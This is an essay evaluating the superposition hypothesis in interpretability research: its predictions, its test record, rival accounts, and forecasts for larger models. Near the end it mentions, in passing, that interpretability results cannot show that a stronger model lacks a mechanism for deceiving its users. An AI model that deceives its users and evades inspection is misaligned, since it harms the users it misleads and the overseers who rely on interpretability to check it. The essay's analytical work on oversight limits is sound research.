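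Much of this could follow from width alone. Two standard deviations of the overlap between random directions is 2/√m, which is 0.044 at a width of 2,048 and 0.022 at 8,192. A larger model would therefore seem to tolerate less overlap even if training had no effect on the vectors. If we put 2/√m into Guha's formula, the exponent is the same at every width, and the capacity stays at about 22 directions per dimension. The overlap between any two features would then shrink as width grows, while the number of features per dimension stayed constant.

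The answer to Elhage and colleagues' question therefore depends on what we measure. Squared overlaps seem to shrink roughly as 1/m, at least for token vectors. Nobody has counted the features in a series of models of different sizes, so we still don't know whether features per dimension rise or fall with model size. Sparse autoencoders can't easily settle this, because the number of features they return depends heavily on the size of the dictionary.

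### Extrapolating to larger models

The theories make several numerical claims about models that nobody has yet built.

| Source | Extrapolation | Where it should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Doubling the width halves the width-related loss | When the width reaches the vocabulary size, or later |
| Liu and Gore | Eight times the parameters halves the size-related loss | If width and depth depart far from the best ratio |
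| Liu and Gore | 64 times the computation halves the reducible loss | If computation is badly divided between model size and data |
| Guo and colleagues | Loss falls as 1/m only above the critical width | Below about E·log(n/E) dimensions |

For these figures, Liu and Gore assume that designers choose the best model shape, which they estimate from the Chinchilla data to be about 64 dimensions of width per layer. When computation is used most efficiently, training time, width and depth contribute to the reducible loss in the ratio 3:2:1. Even on this theory, then, superposition, which affects the loss through width, accounts for only a third of the loss that a bigger training run could remove.

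Liu and colleagues expect the 1/m rule to break down when the width reaches the vocabulary size, because every token could then have its own perpendicular vector. Vocabularies typically have 30,000 to 130,000 tokens, and the widest models in common use have around 8,000 dimensions, so these models would have to be 4 to 16 times wider to reach that point. The number of parameters grows roughly as the cube of the width when a model's proportions stay the same, so they would need 64 to 4,000 times as many parameters.

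The width-related loss should fall slightly faster than 1/m well before it vanishes, because the Welch bound makes the smallest possible mean squared overlap about (1/m)(1 − m/ν), where ν is the number of tokens. With 50,000 tokens, this minimum is 16% below 1/m at a width of 8,192 and half of 1/m at 25,000.

Researchers could test this with less compute by shrinking the vocabulary instead of enlarging the model. If they trained small models on text split into 256 symbols, at widths from 64 to 1,024, overlap between token vectors could no longer limit the models wider than 256 dimensions. If loss kept falling in inverse proportion to width beyond that point, with depth held constant, tokens could not be the features responsible. Liu and colleagues allow for this possibility by suggesting that the vocabulary may be only a lower limit on the number of independent things in language. That would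 reconcile the theory with the result, but the theory would then predict no particular width at which the scaling law must fail, unless someone could determine the true number of features.

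## Did the toy theory lead to the findings or name them afterwards?

The table applies the five questions to eight groups of claims that people have linked to the toy theory. Its entries are judgements about a mixed record, so a single "yes" can cover claims of unequal strength.

| Claims about | Written down before the test? | Already known? | Expected on rival accounts? | Test results | Did a repair predict anything new? |
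|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic neurons | Only that they increase with sparsity (September 2022) | The rest | Yes | Held in toy networks; nobody has tested the sparsity claim in language models | No |
| Linear representation in Othello | The general claim (March 2020), plus a private forecast about this case | No; the published evidence pointed the other way | Not by those who thought the code nonlinear | Linear, in a small network | Yes, and Nanda confirmed some of it |
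| Interpretable features from SAEs | Yes: December 2022 for small models, October 2023 for large ones | Similar results for word embeddings and a 12-layer transformer | Yes | Many interpretable features, but incomplete sets | None needed |
| Feature splitting | Only in passing (December 2022) | No | Yes | Continued in the largest dictionaries | Yes, but rivals implied the same |
| Feature geometry | Polytopes (September 2022), with strong doubts; not circles | Circles, before the 2026 account of them | Yes, for circles | Circles and clusters in language models; polytopes only in toy networks | Yes, confirmed only in small networks |
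| Adversarial examples | Yes (September 2022), as a view someone could hold | The four main facts | Mostly | Strong in synthetic networks, mixed in image classifiers | Not yet |
| Models with less superposition | Yes (September 2022), except for the cost | The cost of cleaner neurons | Partly | Cleaner neurons in mixture-of-experts models; nobody has shown a language model without superposition | Not yet |
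| Loss and width | No; the claim and its test both date from 2025 | The power law, and figures that imply the exponent | Partly | An exponent of about 0.9, where the theory gives 1 | Yes: fixed exponents, without a clean test for width |

All the advance claims in the second column predate the Claude 3 Sonnet results of May 2024.

No row does well on every question, but two narrower claims come close. The first is that attacks transfer between networks because correlations in the data lead the networks to arrange their features similarly. Elhage and colleagues suggested this in 2022, and Stevinson and colleagues later confirmed it in synthetic networks. The non-robust account gives no reason to expect it. The second is that the network's apparently nonlinear representation of the Othello board had a linear one underlying it.

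Both successes came from small networks in which researchers could work out the right answer without the theory. The rules of Othello determine the board after every move, and anyone can calculate the correct class in the synthetic task, so a wrong prediction would have been easy to spot. In both cases, a specific alternative had also led people to expect a different result.

Most of the after-the-fact explanations concern large language models, and they depend on quantities that nobody has measured independently, such as how many features a given layer has or how rare they are. A supporter can choose whatever values fit the result, just as the theory with 20 settings could fit any reading. Results from language models also mostly support the idea that features are directions. The distinctive claim of superposition, that features outnumber dimensions, is best supported in networks whose features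 the researchers chose themselves.

### The case that the theory guided discovery

The people who ran the experiments often credit the 2022 paper. In a comment published with it, Lee Sharkey and his colleagues at Conjecture wrote that its results and "the strategic picture it paints" had inspired their work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Jermyn and colleagues wrote that it had inspired their attempts to build monosemantic toy networks, and the team at Redwood Research said it had inspired its own work. Templeton and colleagues write that the toy paper, combined with the growing difficulty of understanding language models, "triggered efforts to apply dictionary learning to decode superposition".

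Principal component analysis and similar methods can't return more directions than a layer has dimensions. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many institutions, this limitation and the superposition hypothesis together motivated the search for methods that can return more.

As well as raising enthusiasm, the toy theory guided researchers' choice of method. In 2022, a researcher who wanted to understand a layer could inspect its neurons, compute its principal components or train probes. If the theory is right, neurons mix features, there are too few principal components to match the features, and probes find only what someone has already thought of. The remaining option is to learn a large dictionary of features, each of which is rarely active. Lakatos called this kind of guidance a positive heuristic.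 The obstacles that Elhage and colleagues listed, such as not knowing how many features to look for, also turned out to be real.

Only twenty months after the paper on toy networks, Anthropic had a dictionary of 34 million features for a commercial model. Templeton and colleagues compared some of these features with directions calculated by subtracting the activations for a few negative examples from those for a few positive ones. They couldn't interpret any of the calculated directions from the text that most activated them, and most of these directions failed to steer the model, even where the dictionary's features succeeded.

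There are two problems with counting all this as evidence for the theory. First, a theory can motivate an experiment without predicting its result. Columbus sailed west because he thought Asia was much closer than it is. His theory led him to land that Europeans didn't know about, but finding it didn't show that he was right about the distance. Second, interpretable features support the toy theory only to the extent that it made them more likely than rival accounts did, and anyone who knew the earlier work on word embeddings already had reason to expect them.

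The other problem is that Elhage and colleagues did not forecast this success in their 2022 paper. They thought all three of their approaches to superposition, including the search for directions after training, would be very difficult in modern language models.

### Which experiments needed the toy model?

Researchers' testimony is good evidence of what motivated them but weaker evidence of what would have happened without the 2022 paper. For each experiment, it helps to ask separately whether somebody would have run it without the paper and whether the paper predicted the result. The table's answers about what would have happened are guesses based on what people were already doing.

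| Experiment | Would people have run it without the paper? | Did the paper predict the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes on the Othello network | Yes | Only through the older linear representation hypothesis |
| Sparse autoencoders with more features than dimensions | Probably, but later | No; it gave a reason to try them |
| Studies of months and days arranged in circles | Probably | No |
| Fitting loss against model width | Yes, but not the explanation from overlapping directions | No |
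| Comparing neurons in ordinary and mixture-of-experts models | Perhaps | Yes |
| Changing the amount of superposition to change robustness | No | Yes, for toy networks, and tentatively for real ones |

The autoencoders are the most important case and the hardest to judge. Arora and colleagues had already found 2,000 directions shared across word vectors, more than the few hundred dimensions such vectors usually have. Yun and colleagues had then applied dictionary learning to a transformer, and *Zoom In* had proposed the superposition hypothesis for neurons. Researchers would therefore have had both the hypothesis and the method without the toy paper.

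On the other hand, researchers had both for more than two years, and no one made a large effort to combine them on language models. Within three months of the toy paper, Conjecture had tried a larger dictionary, and the work by Huben and colleagues came from a project that Sharkey supervised. The paper therefore plausibly brought overcomplete dictionaries to language models sooner, perhaps by a year or more. That is a contribution to the field, but it doesn't make the theory more likely to be true.

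The toy theory did lead to the robustness experiments. Nobody would have trained networks with varying numbers of features per dimension and then attacked them without a theory in which that number matters, and the theory also implied what the result would be. But the clear successes came in networks much like the toy model, and the results for image classifiers were mixed. The comparison of mixture-of-experts models comes closest to a success in real language models, although accidental overlap would also produce cleaner neurons in models with more neurons.

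### The case that it mainly supplied vocabulary

A sceptic can point out that almost every element of the theory existed before 2022. Sparse coding began with Olshausen and Field, who modelled biological neurons as the hidden causes behind natural images. Interpretability researchers reversed this, treating artificial neurons as the data and features as the hidden causes. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that many papers on embeddings "prefigured modern thinking on superposition", though often in different language. The new terms made old findings sound like confirmations of a new theory.

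The details of the toy model have also held up poorly in large models. Elhage and colleagues found features arranged in regular polytopes, whereas features in language models form circles and clusters. The toy networks had a fixed list of features, but nobody has found a dictionary size at which features stop splitting. The toy networks contained only features, while dictionaries for large models leave out something that matters. Sharkey and colleagues describe a test in which other researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model's loss rose to that of a model trained with only about 10% of GPT-4's computation. The parts of the toy model that did carry over were so general that other accounts implied them too.

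The vocabulary is also flexible enough to absorb failures. Suppose researchers train an autoencoder and find no feature for a concept that interests them. Sharkey and colleagues list several possible explanations:

- The model may not think of the concept in the way people do, in which case the autoencoder is working properly.
- The dictionary may be too small.
- The text used to train the autoencoder may have been too narrow. Autoencoders trained on ordinary text, for example, generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats have one.

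Each of these could be true, and none of them would count against the superposition hypothesis. The linear representation hypothesis has the same problem. Sharkey and colleagues, citing Lewis Smith, distinguish a strong version of it from a weak one. The onion networks count against the strong version, but failing to find a direction for a particular concept can't refute the weak one.

Even interpretable features may not match the quantities a network uses, because an autoencoder could be sorting activations into groups. For example, if a network stores only size and temperature, and a text mentions only candles, ice cubes and glaciers, an autoencoder might return one feature for each object and miss both quantities. A researcher would then describe the three features as concepts in superposition, although the network stored only two quantities.

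Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that attempts to reverse-engineer networks have yielded almost nothing in more than a decade. They note that a model's weights take up terabytes, and doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph without losing the rare cases in which safety problems often arise. They think the field's track record should decide how much attention it gets. In March 2025 Google DeepMind reported that autoencoder features were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and lowered the priority of this work.

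Much of this is true of the findings in large language models. Researchers came to describe polysemantic neurons, circles and feature splitting in terms of superposition, but the theory had not predicted them in any useful detail. Still, the toy theory was more than a vocabulary, because parts of it were wrong. It had led Bricken and colleagues to picture features spaced roughly evenly, but they found that related features lie close together. People have also derived new results from the theory's equations, such as the form of the most effective attack on a small network.

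The track record that Hendrycks and Hiscott describe also covers more than superposition. Of their five examples, only the disappointing autoencoders depend on it. The others are feature visualisation, saliency maps (which mark the parts of an input that influence a decision), the misleading neurons in BERT and a study of one circuit in DeepMind's Chinchilla model. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons. That approach makes sense if individual neurons mix several features, as they would in superposition. Their argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that researchers can fully explain a large model than to doubt that its features overlap.

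### The case against judging a young science by its predictions

Perhaps prediction is the wrong standard. People built steam engines before thermodynamics and used vaccines before they knew about germs. Someone exploring an unfamiliar object may learn more by describing it carefully than by guessing what it will contain. Elhage and colleagues refused to settle on a definition of a feature for a similar reason, and cited a book by Lakatos on how definitions change during research. Templeton and colleagues claimed only that features and superposition are a "pragmatically useful theory", and added that it "still isn't that tested".

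The historian Thomas Kuhn offers a way to judge a theory without counting its predictions. He held that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared framework of concepts, methods and standards. In his account, observations that the paradigm can't explain accumulate until the field enters a crisis and a new paradigm replaces the old one. *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, by elsiejang1, summarises a June 2025 analysis in which Sharkey applied Kuhn's ideas to interpretability.

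On Sharkey's account, researchers from 2012 to 2021 treated single neurons as feature detectors. Polysemantic neurons were an anomaly that this view couldn't explain. Superposition explained them and started a second wave of research, with SAEs as its main tool. The second wave now has its own anomalies, including features that keep splitting with no natural stopping point and circular features that superposition alone doesn't explain. If sciences advance this way, the toy theory succeeded by resolving one anomaly and exposing others.

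Philosophers have offered other standards. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that we should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does, because no one set of parts is the true one. Biologists likewise study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) connects understanding with compression. A good explanation shortens a long list of observations into something from which a person could reproduce them. Superposition seems to meet this standard well, because one simple idea about sharing dimensions covers neurons, autoencoders, adversarial examples and the effect of model width.

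These arguments give good reasons for patience, but the field still needs to make predictions. Sharkey's history weakens the argument for patience based on the field's youth. He argues that interpretability has always had a paradigm, because it inherited its main ideas from neuroscience and earlier neural network research. Distributed representations, feature hierarchies and the practice of disabling parts of a system to see what changes were all decades old. Interpretability therefore shouldn't get the same allowances as a field that started from nothing.

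The philosophers also include prediction in their standards, and Williams and colleagues list it alongside understanding and intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are, among other things, falsifiable, and they count predicting future data as a sign of understanding. When we judge how well an explanation compresses the facts, we also have to count its extra assumptions. To explain polysemantic neurons, for example, we have to add that rare features are in the late layers of an image classifier and in the early layers of a language model. If every new case needs another assumption like this, the explanation is no longer much shorter than the list of facts.

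Elhage and colleagues considered agreement between the toy models' predictions and observations their best validation. Patience with the theory is a good reason to keep working on it, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether the theory is true before using it to vouch for a model's safety.

### Rival programmes

Lakatos warned that judgements of this kind come late, and that a programme's failures don't justify rejecting it until a better one exists. Several rival accounts explain parts of the record at least as well as superposition does. Accidental overlap explains polysemantic neurons, word counts explain the circles of months, and non-robust features explain most of what we know about adversarial examples. None of these accounts covers all eight groups of claims, and most are compatible with superposition. The same network could have accidental overlap in its neurons, circles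 that come from word counts in its training text, and more features than dimensions.

Parameter decomposition is a more general candidate. It divides a network's weights, which stay the same for every input, rather than its activations. It writes the weights W as a sum of components, W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C, and each component should carry out one mechanism, such as recalling that the sky is blue. Removing a component should leave the output unchanged on inputs that don't need its mechanism.

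In a small example, W turns the input (a, b) into (2a, 3b). One component turns it into (2a, 0) and the other into (0, 3b). For the input (1, 0), the output is (2, 0) with or without the second component. For the input (1, 1), both components are needed. Real networks are much harder to divide into components because the mechanisms aren't lined up with the axes and nobody knows how many there are.

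This approach addresses a weakness of SAEs. Sharkey and colleagues point out that an SAE describes what goes into and comes out of a network's mechanisms, but not the mechanisms themselves. A component is also more clearly defined than a feature, since a researcher can delete it and see what happens. As elsiejang1 explains, the components must add up to the actual weights, which limits how finely anyone can divide them. An SAE has no comparable limit on splitting features.

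Parameter decomposition hasn't yet earned much credit by the standards applied to superposition. Sharkey proposed it after the anomalies were known and described it as too immature to show in practice that it resolves them. It attributes the circle of weekdays to some mechanism that does cyclic calculations, but Karkada and colleagues found similar circles for the months in simple word embeddings, which do no calendar arithmetic. A circle can therefore exist without such a mechanism, though the mechanism may explain why a language model keeps or uses one.

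The two programmes also may not disagree about the core of the superposition hypothesis. A network could have separable mechanisms and still represent more features than it has dimensions. Parameter decomposition competes mainly with dictionary learning, which belongs to the hypothesis's protective belt. If it replaced SAEs, the claim that features share dimensions might survive, and researchers might have a better way to test it.

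A test between dictionary learning and parameter decomposition would need a case in which they imply different results. For example, researchers could train a small network on several tasks that use the same features in different calculations. Dictionary learning should return the shared features whichever task is running, and parameter decomposition should return a separate component for each calculation. Researchers could then use each description alone to predict which abilities the network would lose after a specific change to its weights. The description that gave better predictions would have an advantage, even if the other set of parts looked tidier.

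### Extrapolating to stronger models

Mechanistic extrapolation means inferring properties of future models from a theory of how present models work inside. It depends on the theory being right about present models and on future models sharing the same mechanism. The record supports some kinds of inference much better than others.

The record most strongly supports predictions about new inputs to a model that researchers have already studied. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from a circuit that long lists would mislead their sparse network. Lu and colleagues used the angles between concepts to predict which combinations a language model would get wrong. Nanda predicted how edits to the Othello network would change its moves. In each case the researchers had access to the model's activations or weights and could check the prediction soon afterwards.

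Researchers have reasonable support for the general claim that stronger models will represent many concepts as directions that people can find and change. They have seen such directions in word embeddings, a one-layer transformer and a commercial model. Much of the confidence comes from these repeated observations rather than from the toy theory, since someone who had never heard of superposition would make the same forecast by extending the pattern.

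Numerical claims have weaker support. Quadrupling a model's width should cut the width-related part of the loss by a factor of 4 according to the theory of Liu and colleagues, and by a factor of about 3.5 according to the exponent of 0.91 that they fitted to existing models. At sixteen times the width, the factors are 16 and about 12.5. For models not much larger than today's, the fitted trend is at least as good a guide as the theory. The theory would add more if it could predict the width at which the trend must end, but it can't yet.

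The record doesn't support claims that a stronger model lacks something, such as a mechanism for deceiving its users. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They expected that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computation than training the model had. Their estimate agrees with Conjecture's 2022 warning, though nobody has tried to find them all. If the text used to train an autoencoder can determine whether it finds a feature for refusal in a present model, a clean result for that model is weak evidence about its successor.

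Another risk, unrelated to superposition, is that people may not be able to understand the algorithms that networks learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on the conjecture that people can, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Even if a stronger model's features were still directions, they might stand for concepts that no one has.

The main alternative is to extend behavioural trends by measuring how successive models perform and continuing the curve. Each new model tests the curve, nobody has to decide what a feature is, and forecasters can see how often earlier extensions were right. But this method lacks a theory. elsiejang1 notes that scaling laws, the best-known curves of this kind, rest on straight lines on logarithmic plots without an agreed explanation. Forecasters also can't use a curve to anticipate a change that hasn't yet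 affected performance.

Two models can also behave identically on every test while using different methods. One might close lists by counting brackets and another by averaging a signal, as the network that Gao and colleagues studied does. Both would score perfectly on short lists, so the behavioural trend would be the same for both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a model from one that also matches its internal steps. Only the second kind would let someone foresee that the averaging model will fail on long lists.

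The toy theory and measured trends are more useful together than as competitors. Williams and colleagues call the contrast between mechanistic and behavioural evidence misleading, because a system's behaviour on carefully chosen edge cases can reveal which algorithm it uses. The superposition record gives no reason to prefer the toy theory to a well-measured trend for forecasting how capable the next model will be. The theory is more useful for suggesting where a trend might break, which researchers can then test on existing models.

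Mechanistic forecasts could gain more trust the same way behavioural ones do. Before the next model in an open family appears, researchers could publish predictions of how much its token vectors will overlap on average and how many of 100 named concepts a dictionary of a given size will cover. They could compare these predictions with a simple extrapolation from earlier models. If the theory repeatedly did better than the extrapolation, that would be a reason to use it for models that nobody has built.
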